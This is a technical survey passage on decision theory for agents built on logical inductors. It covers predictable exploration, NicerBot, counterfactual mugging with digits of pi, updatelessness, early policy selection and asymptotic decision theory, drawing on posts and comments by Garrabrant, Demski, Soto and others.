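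Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Whatever the prediction, taking two boxes yields 5 more than taking one, but an agent that always takes one box gets 10 and an agent that always takes two gets 5. The learning agent cannot settle on taking one box, even if its rate of exploration falls toward zero. If it explores only finitely many times, the theorem no longer rules this out, but the agent may not have tried its other options enough to know their value.

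Similar situations probably arise outside thought experiments. Suppose a self-driving car tests careful and aggressive driving on random days. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving looks good. Once many such cars drive carefully all the time, other drivers may learn to cut them off, making careful driving slower and less safe than it was in the test.

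### Predictable exploration

*Predictable Exploration* (2017) proposes that the agent explore in a way that others can foresee. In Garrabrant's problem, the market would then expect each exploratory 5, so the agent would get 105 for it, compared with 10 for an expected 10. The agent would learn what it gets from reliably taking each action, and would choose 5.

Exploration raises two difficulties. First, if the agent's own logical inductor can predict the exploration, the agent again knows what it will do, and its expectations about the other action may be undefined or absurd. Second, an agent that predictably cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives the other player a reason to defect, so it would learn that cooperating leads to bad outcomes.

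To deal with the second difficulty, the post suggests exploring policies instead of single actions. One such policy, called NicerBot, estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate and then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Let *c* be the other player's probability of cooperating, and let NicerBot cooperate with probability *c* + δ, where δ is small. With the payoffs given earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player gets

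2(*c* + δ) + (1 − *c*) = 1 + *c* + 2δ

on average, so it does best by cooperating as often as possible. If the agent explores by predictably being NicerBot for a round, the other player has reason to cooperate, and the agent learns that this policy works.

This strategy works only if the other player accounts for NicerBot's response. A player that treats NicerBot's probability of cooperating as fixed gains 1 by defecting, and according to the post, standard evidential and causal agents built on logical inductors defect. A shrewder player might also defect to teach the agent that it must offer better terms.

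Addressing the first difficulty requires exploration that the agent can't foresee when it chooses but that others can. The post gets this by having an early state of the market, which has run for only *f*(*n*) steps, choose the policy. This early state can't predict its own exploration, but other agents that run for *n* steps can work out what it chose. The agent then runs its own market for *n* steps and feeds the resulting late state into the chosen policy to get an action. Early policy selection has the same structure.

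A commenter on the post explained the two stages in terms of links between the agent and whatever predicts it. The chicken rule and ordinary exploration cut every such link they can, including those that let a partner rely on the agent. An agent that predictably chooses a policy can cut only the harmful links. For example, it can make itself predictable when it wants to cooperate, and choose a policy of randomizing when an opponent would exploit a prediction.

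In exchange, the agent has to choose its policy with a less informed market. The policies must also be simple enough for the early state to evaluate. A rule that covers every possible late state would be far too large, so the post suggests policies that depend on a few key beliefs, such as the probability that the other player cooperates. It leaves open how the agent should choose these beliefs.

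## Which of its own calculations an agent should disregard

Exploring in a foreseeable way lets an agent learn what it gains from being predictable. It doesn't help an agent that knows something its predictor doesn't, which is the second obstacle in Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. Let *b* be a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows *b* when it chooses between taking 5 and taking 10. The predictor has far more computing power and can work out what the agent would do for either value of *b*, but doesn't know which value is real. Leaving out the scale factor again, the agent gets

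amount taken + 100 · *b* · *Q*

where *Q* is the predictor's probability that the agent takes 5 if *b* = 0. When *b* is 1, the reward therefore depends on what the agent would have done had *b* been 0.

| Policy | Payoff if *b* = 0 | Payoff if *b* = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take 5 if *b* = 0, take 10 if *b* = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
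| Take 10 if *b* = 0, take 5 if *b* = 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

Once the agent knows *b*, taking 10 always looks better by 5. If *b* is 0, the prediction doesn't affect the agent's payoff. If *b* is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done with *b* = 0. An agent that learns the value of each action therefore settles on always taking 10 and averages 10 instead of 57.5. Before it learns *b*, it would want to commit to a different policy.

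Garrabrant argues that such situations are common. If someone refuses to answer questions only when they have something to hide, refusing reveals that they are hiding something. To be able to keep a secret, they may also have to refuse when they have nothing to hide, and accept the social consequences. He says poker is all about this.

The best policy in the table still uses *b*, since the agent takes 10 when *b* is 1. Disregarding a calculation here means leaving its result out when comparing policies, while allowing the chosen policy to depend on it. In a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky similarly says that an updateless agent still learns, but responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted.

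### No prior to return to

An agent with an ordinary Bayesian prior can easily find the best policy. This prior gives each value of *b* a probability of one half and describes how the game works in either case. After learning *b*, the agent can go back to this prior and compare the averages.

A logical inductor does not reach its current beliefs by conditioning a prior. Its prices on day *n* result from *n* days of trading, and conditioning the first day's prices on the theorems proved since then would not reproduce them. The agent can look up the prices from an earlier day, but using them would discard more than one fact, because the earlier market also had worse beliefs about the predictor, the payoffs and everything else.

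*Universal Inductors* describes a version of logical induction that seemed to provide the missing prior. A universal inductor is a sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. It is a logical inductor whose deductive process outputs no theorems. Unlike an ordinary logical inductor, it gives a proper probability distribution on every day, not only in the limit, which makes conditional probabilities easier to work with.

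We can get beliefs about arithmetic from a universal inductor by letting each bit in the string stand for a statement (1 for true, 0 for false) and conditioning on the theorems proved so far. Conditioning on theorems of PA gives a logical inductor for PA, and likewise for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Since theorems now look like observations, an agent could choose its policy using the unconditioned distribution, then look up that policy's response to the theorems it discovers.

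In his post on the two obstacles, Garrabrant reports that universal inductors do not work for this purpose. The agent needs uncertainty about what calculations will output, but the unconditioned distribution represents uncertainty about which theory is true.

The digits of pi show the difference. The limiting distribution gives a positive probability to every infinite string that a program can print, and a short program can print the digits of pi, so they have some positive probability *c*. After we condition on the first *k* digits, the probability that all later digits match pi is *c* divided by the total probability of strings that begin with those *k* digits. That total shrinks toward *c* as *k* grows, so the probability approaches 1. If *c* is 0.001 and the total has fallen to 0.00101, the probability is about 99%.

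The distribution therefore comes to predict distant digits of pi without being given any axioms of arithmetic. A universal inductor that has run only briefly may still be unsure of a distant digit, but that is because it has done little calculation, not because it has seen no theorems.

### Supposing that a digit is different

An agent that already knows the digit can do surprisingly well in a counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega pays $2 if a distant binary digit of pi is 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 had the digit been 0. The agent has calculated the digit and gives the wrong value a small probability *δ*. The policy of paying is then worth

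- 2(1 − *δ*) − *δ* = 2 − 3*δ* if the digit is 1, so the agent adopts it and collects $2;
- 2*δ* − (1 − *δ*) = 3*δ* − 1 if the digit is 0, so the agent refuses to pay.

This agent collects whenever the digit is 1 and never pays. It can safely adopt the policy of paying because it is nearly sure that nobody will ask it to pay. If it has calculated a 1 and then hears that the digit is 0, it can infer that it is inside a counterlogical that Omega is considering.

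There may be no clean way to change a single mathematical fact, even if Omega also imagines the agent's calculation coming out as 0 so that the agent notices nothing. A powerful logical inductor contains traders that compute pi by familiar methods, by methods nobody has discovered yet, by random sampling and by calculations on encrypted data. Some check their own work and report an error if anyone has tampered with it. Others could store digits in the price of an obscure statement for other traders to read. To fool all of these traders, Omega would have to change other facts to match the false digit, and then still others to match those.

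For some facts, it isn't clear what imagining them to be false would mean. Suppose an agent chooses its policy with an algorithm that uses the singular-value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix. It makes no sense to ask what the algorithm would output if matrices had no such decomposition. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein nevertheless argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs an account of logically impossible suppositions. The difficulty of changing a digit of pi shows how much such an account would have to specify, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

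Omega could instead do something like Nesov's surgery, altering the calculations of pi that it recognizes and leaving the rest alone. The result then depends on how the agent thinks. Suppose the real digit is 1 and consider two agents:

- Agent A computes the digit in obscure ways that Omega's surgery misses. In the altered run, A still believes the digit is 1, infers that it is inside a counterlogical and pays. Omega therefore gives the real A $2.
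- Agent B computes the digit in ways that Omega recognizes. In the altered run, B believes the digit is 0 and refuses to pay. The real B gets nothing.

A and B may give the same answers to every ordinary question. Omega rewards A for how it carries out a calculation rather than for what it would do, so the game is a poor test of a decision theory. An agent that knew how Omega operates could rewrite itself to pay whenever its beliefs showed signs of the surgery. This works only if Omega simulates the rewritten agent. If Omega instead assumes that the agent would have seen a 0 before the game began and rewritten itself to refuse, the agent gets nothing.

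A mugging can use a digit of pi without any tampering. Suppose 10⁵ steps of calculation reveal nothing about whether the 10¹⁰th digit is odd or even, but 10¹⁰⁰ steps are enough for anyone to compute it. Omega first thinks for 10⁵ steps and estimates the probability *p* that the agent will pay $1 if the digit is odd. Later, everyone has 10¹⁰⁰ steps. If the digit is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability *p*. If it is odd, the agent chooses whether to pay the $1.

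If Omega predicts correctly, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50 by everyone's early beliefs, and refusing is worth nothing. Omega never needs to imagine a false digit because it predicts before it knows the real one. There is also a clear cutoff, since the agent should disregard anything that takes more than 10⁵ steps to discover. The objection about altered calculations therefore applies to predictors that already know the digit, but not to every problem in which an agent gains by disregarding a calculation.

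### Calculations the predictor leaves alone

An agent shouldn't disregard more of its calculations than it has to. Suppose an auxiliary bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a second bit matches it 75% of the time. Omega pays the agent $2 if the second bit is 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 if the second bit had been 0. The agent is allowed to look at the auxiliary bit before choosing its policy.

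An agent that always pays gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 on average. An agent that looks at the auxiliary bit first should refuse if it is 0, because paying would then be worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.25. If the bit is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25. The bit is 1 half the time, so looking first is worth $0.625 on average.

This result depends on what Omega imagines when the second bit is 1. The calculation assumes that Omega changes the second bit to 0 and keeps the auxiliary bit as it really is. Omega might instead set both bits to 0 in the imagined case:

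| When asked, the agent | Omega keeps the auxiliary bit | Omega sets the auxiliary bit to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Pays only if the auxiliary bit is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |
| Pays only if the auxiliary bit is 0 | −$0.125 | $0.625 |
| Never pays | $0 | $0 |

If Omega sets the auxiliary bit to 0, an agent that looks and updates gets nothing. When it sees a 0, the reward is too unlikely to justify paying. When it sees a 1, Omega's prediction depends only on what the agent would have done after seeing a 0, so paying is a pure loss. This agent needs to choose its policy before it looks.

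The general rule is that the agent can safely update on anything the predictor keeps fixed. Let *x* be this information and let *s* be a policy for responding to everything else. If the payoff after *x* doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after a different *x*, then

Σₓ *P(x)* · maxₛ E[*U* | *x*, *s*] ≥ maxₛ Σₓ *P(x)* · E[*U* | *x*, *s*]

The left side is the value of choosing a separate policy for each *x*, and the right side is the value of using one policy for every *x*. Choosing separately can't be worse, because the agent could choose the same policy each time. This is the usual proof that free information never hurts, with policies in place of actions. It relies on ordinary probability theory, so it doesn't strictly apply to a logical inductor.

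The condition is harder to meet for calculations. Omega can keep the auxiliary bit fixed because that bit is compatible with either value of the second bit, but a mathematical clue is often incompatible with one of the possible answers. For example, if a number is divisible by 3, Omega can't suppose that the number is a large prime while keeping that fact fixed.

In the comments on his *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski asks how many rules of thumb about primes an agent should use if a mugging depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. To see why this matters, suppose the number has 100 digits, and Omega pays $10,000 if it is prime, provided the agent would have paid $100 if it were not. About one in 230 numbers of this size is prime. If *p* is the agent's probability that the number is prime, the expected value of a policy of paying is 10,000*p* − 100(1 − *p*) dollars.

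| What the agent takes into account | Probability of a prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about primes, so it guesses | 1/2 | $4,950 |
| How common primes of this size are | 1/230 | −$56 |
| Also that the number is odd | 2/230 | −$12 |
| Also that 3 does not divide it | 3/230 | $32 |
| A full test, which finds that it is not prime | 0 | −$100 |

The agent's choice changes three times as it takes more into account. An agent that guesses at even odds clearly ignores too much, and one that runs the full test defeats the purpose of choosing in advance. Nothing in the problem determines which of the rows in between is right.

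### Who gains from disregarding a calculation

Demski's post distinguishes problems by who benefits when an agent disregards information. In the cases he calls all-upside, the agent itself is better off in the situation where it decides. His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor will do. If the agent treats the prediction as settled, it takes both boxes, and the predictor can anticipate this. If it chooses as though it hadn't worked out the prediction, it can take one box and receive the million dollars.

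In mixed-upside cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to a possible version of the agent that the deciding agent no longer believes is real. Garrabrant's hidden bit is another such case, since an agent that sees *b* = 0 gives up 5 for a reward it would get only if *b* were 1.

In counterfactual mugging, whether the agent should pay depends on its prior probability of having to pay. In the symmetric mugging, paying is better however the coin lands, so this probability doesn't matter. Demski considers a choice much more objectively good if it is good under any probabilities. Such choices are especially useful when the uncertainty is about calculations, because it is unclear which beliefs should count as the prior.

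Demski suggests using one mechanism that handles all-upside cases perfectly and another that gives a weaker guarantee in mixed-upside cases. He notes that some decision theories already handle only all-upside cases. Using separate mechanisms would allow progress on Agent Simulates Predictor without first settling how many rules about primes to use. When someone later asked how this had worked out, he said he still used the distinction but hadn't gained much from tackling the two kinds of cases separately.

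A commenter disputed that the gains go to different people in the two kinds of problem, arguing that in both, a different possible version of the agent benefits. The commenter said the difference is that an agent asked to pay in a counterfactual mugging exists whatever it decides, while an agent in Agent Simulates Predictor can make its present situation impossible by choosing differently. Demski agreed but thought this might be a separate distinction from his own. Under either description, an all-upside choice doesn't require the agent to weigh an outcome it knows to be false.

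### What reflective consistency requires

Another commenter objected that reflective consistency requires full updatelessness, so an agent can't be updateless only in all-upside cases. The commenter considered reflectively inconsistent theories a waste of time to study because an AI would soon replace them.

Demski replied that reflective consistency might be incompatible with logical uncertainty. He thought the right theory might achieve reflective consistency without being fully updateless in mixed-upside cases. Otherwise, researchers might have to give up reflective consistency and find another way to get what they wanted from it.

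The commenter then developed a model using proofs. The agent can search short proofs, and the predictor can search medium-length proofs, which is enough to simulate the agent. Finding the value of the coin takes a long proof. The agent adds up what it would get under both values of the coin. It finds a short proof that paying brings −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other, for a total of $9,900, so it pays.

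The agent pays only because it can't work out what happens if it refuses. The predictor pays out when it can prove "if the coin comes up against the agent, the agent pays", read as a material conditional. If a medium-length proof showed that the coin came up in the agent's favor, the predictor could prove this conditional for every agent, including those that refuse. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that the coin is hard to compute, which it can't do if it is limited to short proofs.

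Demski answered that a logical inductor doesn't need such a proof. It could judge from experience, or from common assumptions in cryptography, that a calculation is hard. If it can't tell, it is right to allow for the possibility that the predictor will find the answer. This seems a good reply to the objection about proofs, but it works only if the inductor has had time to form those judgments.

It is also unclear whose ignorance the agent should use. Suppose Omega says it would have paid the agent $100 if the second prime number were 4, provided the agent would pay $1 if it weren't. A commenter suggested that the agent should ask how Omega chose the statement, rather than pretend not to know that the second prime is 3. If Omega chooses true and false statements equally often, a policy of paying gains an average of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $1 = $49.50 per game. If Omega chooses only false statements,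 the policy loses $1 every time. The agent can compare these cases using everything it knows about arithmetic, because its uncertainty is about Omega.

Demski objected to using Omega's beliefs in place of the agent's. If an agent always thought a world incredibly unlikely, it shouldn't give up $10 for the sake of $1 million in that world just because Omega thought the world likely. The agent also stays reflectively consistent if it chooses by its own prior.

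He then considered an Omega that simulates the agent with an altered prior, under which the unlikely world seems likely. He concluded that an agent may want to rewrite itself in response to such an Omega without being reflectively inconsistent. He held that an agent is inconsistent when it regrets the choices it will make after its beliefs change in foreseeable ways during normal operation. Omega can therefore fairly show a copy of the agent evidence that the agent itself might see, but cannot fairly give the copy a completely different prior. By this test, the agent must still pay in the version where everyone starts with 10⁵ steps, because computing the digit later is part of its normal operation, but it need not prepare for every way Omega might tamper with its calculations.

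The requirement itself is also open to dispute. A commenter under Soto's post pointed out that an agent following sophisticated choice, a standard theory in philosophy, refuses to pay but never abandons its plans, because it predicts what it will want to do later and plans only what it expects to carry out. Dai replied that never abandoning a plan is a weaker requirement than the one he has in mind. If the agent could rewrite its decision theory before learning how the coin landed, it would switch to one under which it pays.

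In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni rejects the requirement that earlier and later selves agree. He draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which holds that a person at different times is no more a single decision-maker than two different people are. If he is right, the later agent makes no mistake by refusing to pay, even though the earlier one would have wanted it to. This doesn't rebut the commenter's prediction that an AI able to rewrite itself would become an agent that pays. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) examine when agents preserve their properties over time and sketch results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

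### Disregarding observations but not calculations

A commenter under Soto's post suggested avoiding these difficulties by updating on every calculation but on no observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it can still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that the commenter expects to be common. It loses money when the coin is logical. The commenter accepted this loss because they expected such cases to be rare, and added that the agent could sometimes make up for it by committing itself in advance or building another agent.

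Soto doubted there is a sharp line between facts learned by calculation and facts learned by observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument against a similar division in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. He also expected situations equivalent to counterfactual mugging to arise when agents bargain. Committing in advance doesn't avoid the problem, because an agent that commits before thinking much may commit to something bad.

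The commenter replied that the line between observations and calculations is clear enough for a program. Given a prior over possible universes and a channel through which observations arrive, a designer can build an agent that disregards the channel's contents and updates on everything it calculates. For agents with that design, this answers the objection about the line, but not the one about bad commitments. The commenter didn't claim to solve that problem and was willing to lose some value for a simpler theory.

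Demski comes close to the same position in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. He thinks it is still worth being updateless about the world, but that updatelessness doesn't seem to make sense for calculations. He is uncomfortable treating the two so differently because he suspects they can't be cleanly separated. One alternative he mentions is an agent that learns to get the right answers in the problems that motivated UDT, instead of relying on a fixed prior to produce them.

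Ideally, an agent's early beliefs would allow for everything its later calculations might show, so that a policy chosen using those beliefs would respond well to each result. Demski says researchers have not yet found anything like this. His compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* is early policy selection. The agent runs an inductor, uses the inductor's early state to choose a policy, and disregards everything it calculates afterward. What it disregards therefore depends on how long it runs the inductor before choosing.

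## When to fix the policy

In early policy selection, the agent uses a logical inductor's early state, reached after *f*(*n*) steps, to choose how it will use the late state, reached after *n* steps. Demski's example of a suitably slow *f* is log *n*. With base-10 logarithms, an agent that can think for 10¹² steps fixes its policy after 12 steps.

### The algorithm

The agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* faces a numbered sequence of decision problems and has *n* steps for problem *n*. It cares only about its utility in the present problem, *U*(*n*), and not about any total over the sequence. It proceeds as follows:

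1. Run the inductor for *m* = *f*(*n*) steps.
2. Take a set of programs, each of which accepts a market state as input and returns an action. Use the early state to estimate the agent's utility given that it adopts each program.
3. Adopt the program with the highest estimate. In occasional rounds that the early state cannot predict, explore by adopting a random program instead.
4. Run the inductor on to step *n*.
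5. Give the late state to the adopted program and take the action it returns.

For a program *p*, the estimate in step 2 is

E_m[*U*(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m*, and the agent adopts *p* on problem *x*]

The formula uses *x* instead of *n* because the early market may not yet trade any statement that mentions a number as large as *n*. The early state therefore estimates the value of *p* for an unspecified problem with the same *m*. For example, if *f*(*n*) is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, rounded down, problem 1,000,000 has *m* = 19, as does every problem from 524,288 to 1,048,575. Demski expects this to do little harm because the adopted program can look up statements about the true *n* in the late state.

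Demski also assumes that traders who use exponential time can't exploit the market, which gives the early state good beliefs about statements that mention *m*. According to *Logical Inductors Contain Logical Inductors Over Other Complexity Classes*, every ordinary logical inductor contains such a market, made up of its prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where each number is the square of the one before. One step of Demski's market can therefore correspond to a great many steps of an ordinary one.

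Paul Christiano asked in a comment on the post whether Demski's version improves on UDT 2. Demski replied that he could define his version precisely, and that it is only mostly updateless, with *f* determining how much. He did not expect it to solve any problem that UDT 2 would get wrong.

### How fast the set of policies can grow

A fixed set of programs might leave out the best one, so the agent keeps adding programs as *n* increases. If it adds them too quickly, most of the set will be programs whose values the early state cannot yet estimate accurately. Each program's estimate eventually becomes accurate, but by then the agent has added many more. If the agent chooses the program with the highest estimate, it then tends to pick one whose estimate is too high.

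Suppose there are ten programs, all worth $0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be $10 too high or $10 too low. Each estimate is right on average. But the probability that at least one is too high is 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or 99.9%, so the agent nearly always adopts a program worth $10 less than estimated. Now add a program worth $15. Half the time its estimate is $5, and then the agent almost always picks a worthless program instead.

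Traders can correct this if the set grows slowly enough. If the adopted program is regularly worth less than its estimate by some amount *δ*, a trader can profit by betting against it. The trader may be unable to single out the program that will be adopted, because its orders must vary continuously with prices and the adopted program can change abruptly. It can instead bet against every program whose estimate is within *ε* of the highest, where *ε* is smaller than *δ*. The bets on programs that the agent doesn't adopt lapse, and the remaining bet makes money on average. A market that no trader can exploit therefore cannot keep overestimating the adopted program in this way.

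To place these bets, the trader has to look through the whole set in the time available to traders in the early market, and *ε* has to shrink as *n* grows. This limits how fast the agent can add programs. Demski did not work out the limit, though he thought it quite likely that a suitable rate exists. Even if one does, the argument shows only that the overestimates disappear in the long run, so the agent could still choose badly on any particular problem.

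### The late state as an observation

Here a policy takes the late state as its observation. The agent uses the early state to compare programs before it knows what prices the market will reach. Demski notes the similarity to observation counterfactuals, statements of the form "*S*(*o*) = *a*". The comparison conditions on the agent adopting a program, which determines what the agent would do for every possible late state, including those that never occur.

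One program updates, taking the action with the highest expected utility according to the late state, as an ordinary agent built on a logical inductor would. Other programs use the late state more selectively. In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, one program might pay whenever Omega asks. Another might pay only if the late state gives at least a 90% probability that Omega keeps its promises. This second program uses what the inductor has worked out about Omega but ignores the digit.

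Demski's reason for giving the program a late state is that most of the interesting programs do little work themselves. They might compare the expected utilities of a few actions, or read off the probability that another player will cooperate, and leave the rest to the inductor. Without a late state, an early state that can choose any program could still choose one that runs its own inductor or forms beliefs in some other way. Early policy selection would then amount to letting an agent build whatever successor it likes. Demski thought it would make sense to limit the programs' running time but did not set a limit. He wrote that good policies would ideally have a legible structure, so that the agent would not be choosing programs blindly.

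### Too early and too late

The early state has to come after the inductor's beliefs have become sensible but before the inductor learns what the agent should disregard. In counterfactual mugging with Nesov's stakes of $100 and $10,000, suppose the digit is even, so Omega asks for the $100. Suppose also that the inductor's prices for such digits become sensible after 1,000 steps, that the inductor needs *t* = 100,000 steps to compute this digit, and that *n* is 10¹².

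| Rule for *f*(*n*) | Steps before the agent chooses | Early probability of "even" | Early value of paying | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log₁₀ *n* | 12 | Arbitrary, say 0.995 | −$49.50 | Refuse |
| Cube root of *n* | 10,000 | 0.5 | $4,950 | Pay |
| Square root of *n* | 1,000,000 | 1 | −$100 | Refuse |

The late state is the same in all three rows, since after 10¹² steps the inductor knows that the digit is even. The agent pays only if *f*(*n*) is at least 1,000 and less than 100,000. With the cube root, this holds when *n* is between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵. With the logarithm, it holds when *n* is between 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The logarithm works over a much wider range, but only once the agent has an enormous amount of computing power.

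Demski considers this a trade-off. A slower-growing *f* lets the agent pay when the digit is easier to compute, but the agent must also take crazier possibilities seriously, and it takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies. He claims only that the agent converges to paying if the digits stay too hard for the early market to compute. For example, if the digit in problem *n* takes √*n* steps to compute, an agent using the cube-root rule always chooses its policy before the market has computed the digit. If every digit takes 100,000 steps, any *f* that keeps growing will eventually give the market enough time to compute the digit before the agent chooses.

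A designer who knew both limits could choose an *f* between them, but the theorems about logical inductors don't give a time by which prices become sensible. There may also be no suitable time. Suppose the market's prices take 200,000 steps to reflect the rules of Omega's game well enough to compare paying with refusing. The prices will then reveal the digit before they can be used to value either policy. The agent can leave many questions to the late state, but it must first answer the ones it needs to choose a program.

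Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent look for muggings at the beginning and decide how to respond as soon as it detects one. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor for the agent to recognize a mugging or work out how to respond. He also doubted that information divides neatly into what the agent should ignore and what it should use. Choosing a policy avoids that division, because the agent can then use the same information in one way and disregard it in another.

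The two limits may be harder to reconcile for an agent that relies on proofs. A comment under *Predictable Exploration* considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent will take only that box. Omega has less time than the agent but reasons in a stronger system than PA, which the agent uses. An agent that stopped early and took one box would get the million dollars. To see that it should stop, it would have to prove two things at the same moment:

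- It is still early enough for Omega to prove what the agent does if it acts now.
- Omega reaches no false conclusions in the time it has, so the agent can't get the money from both boxes.

The comment argues that the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes such a moment very unlikely. A logical inductor can learn from experience to trust Omega's stronger system without proving that system reliable, so the inductor quite likely does have a suitable period.

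Demski doubts that any one moment is the correct one for fixing the policy. An agent can't replace itself with different programs as an outsider can, but it can reason about the problem much as an outsider would by going back to an early state. Each amount of processing gives a different version of the problem, and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* concludes that none stands out as correct, although some have most of the properties we want. Demski would be surprised to find a principled way to choose *f*, but equally surprised if nothing formal could be said about the choice.

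### Letting an earlier state decide

Richard Ngo proposed adding another stage in a comment on the post. The agent would use the inductor's state after *f*(*f*(*n*)) steps to decide how to use the state after *f*(*n*) steps, and then use that second state to decide how to use the late state. He asked whether there was any reason not to do this, at least when *n* is large enough.

If *f* is a logarithm, the new first stage has very little time to think. With logarithms to base 10 and *n* = 10¹⁰⁰, the second stage has 100 steps and the first has 2. *Predictable Exploration* had already considered such chains and found that the agent must still settle which stage is the earliest that can safely have any power. We want to decide at the earliest stage that can decide sensibly, but it isn't clear what "sensibly" should mean.

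Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better in principle to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. Errors in either direction can be serious. An AI that is updateless about too much might give control to entities that its early beliefs allowed for but that we don't think exist. An AI that is updateless about too little might miss the benefits of superrational cooperation across a multiverse, in which agents cooperate because they expect others who reason alike to reach the same decision.

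Martín Soto agreed that more stages can help in particular cases, and said he and Demski had worked on some. But each added stage lets an even less informed state of the agent influence the decision. This makes the agent less likely to choose after learning too much, but more likely to choose foolishly. The designer still has to decide how fast *f* grows.

Soto argued that no general solution is possible, because an agent that fixes its policy too early hasn't updated on enough information, and one that fixes it too late has updated on too much. To avoid both, the agent must already know which information to use. It could find this out by thinking hard, but then it would have updated on the results. It could also start with the right prior by luck. In the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a commenter suggested building software that detects when information would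 harm it and changes how it will respond. Soto answered that the detection procedure raises the same problem. If it uses all the agent's information, the agent has already updated. Otherwise, the choice still depends on the agent's early beliefs.

This is a strong argument that no rule for *f* works whatever the agent's early beliefs are. As Soto says, some rules may still work well for the beliefs and problems an agent is likely to have.

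### More time for longer questions

Early policy selection fixes one thinking time for each *n*. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* proposes an early state that can think a little longer when given a longer question. A later version of the agent may need the early state's opinion on something the early state has no explicit belief about. The number of statements a logical inductor has explicit beliefs about on day *n* grows only polynomially with *n*, but there may be exponentially many questions about what an action would lead to in some situation. The early state can't hold a complete list of answers, so it should contain a method for answering questions.

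A method that runs for long enough on a question may reveal what the agent was supposed to disregard. The post calls this smuggling in computation and proposes to prevent it by making the thinking time proportional to the length of the question. The trillionth digit of pi then gets about 12 units of time and the quadrillionth about 15, which is far too little to compute either. The agent can therefore pay in a mugging that uses one of these digits.

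If Omega instead uses an easy fact, such as the third digit of pi, the post's intuition is that the agent should keep its money. Similarly, the agent refuses to pay if the mugging depends on whether 206,892,346 is even, because anyone can tell that it is as soon as they read the number.

The rule makes the agent's choice depend on how Omega phrases the question. Omega can say "the billionth digit" or spell out the position as a billion 1s added together. In the second case, the agent has time to compute the digit before Omega finishes talking, and it refuses to pay. The post accepts this result, even though the digit is the same in both cases.

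An ordinary logical inductor cannot answer questions one at a time, because the price of each statement may depend on the prices of all the others. The post changes the market by sorting statements by length into an infinite series of levels. A trader betting on one level may use only prices from that level or lower ones, on the same day or earlier. It can spend only the money it brought up from the level below or left there the day before. The market can then price a long statement by working through finitely many levels, and no trader can overspend by betting on infinitely many statements. The post reports that many technical obstacles remain and does not present this as the final answer.

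A commenter thought that the right response to such a mugging depends on whether Omega had already computed the digit when it made its offer and whether it would really have paid, not on how hard the digit is to compute. On this view, an agent could refuse a mugging on a hard digit or accept one on an easy digit, contrary to any rule based on thinking time.

### Testing models over a sequence

Two other approaches judge strategies over a sequence of problems instead of fixing a policy at an early state. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes an agent with a finite list of strategies and a finite list of models. Each model predicts the utility that each strategy would bring in the agent's place. On each problem, the agent discards any model whose prediction for the agent itself doesn't match reality. This test becomes stricter over time. The agent then picks the remaining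 model with the highest predicted utility and follows the best strategy in that model.

If a model predicts too much reward, the agent tries it, gets less than expected and eventually stops using it. The agent can therefore correct overestimates without exploring at random, but only if its list of models is finite. Suppose that in the first model a button gives one electric shock and then rewards forever, in the second it gives two shocks and then rewards forever, and so on without end. If the button only ever gives shocks, some model always predicts a reward on the next press, so the agent keeps pressing.

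The improved write-up disproves the original theory's theorem that choosing the best strategy in a model does at least as well in the long run as every strategy on the list. In one counterexample, an agent scores 1 if it makes the same move as an opponent who goes left or right with the same probabilities as the agent. Always going left and always going right both score 1. The original procedure gives equally good strategies equal probability, so the two players match only half the time and the agent's average score is 1/2.

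Another counterexample is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which Omega predicts which of two boxes the agent's decision theory will take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, which is worth $10 to the agent. The agent takes each box about half the time, so each seems to it to be worth about $500. But it always takes the box without the money and averages about $5. Someone who ignored the theory and always took the plain box would average about $500.

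The write-up therefore allows only models it calls regret-free, meaning that an agent optimizing for such a model would never do better by optimizing for another. Its conjecture is that the agent then does at least as well, on average and in the long run, as one that optimizes for any single model the first agent hasn't ruled out. The write-up leaves the conjecture unproven and says it is probably false.

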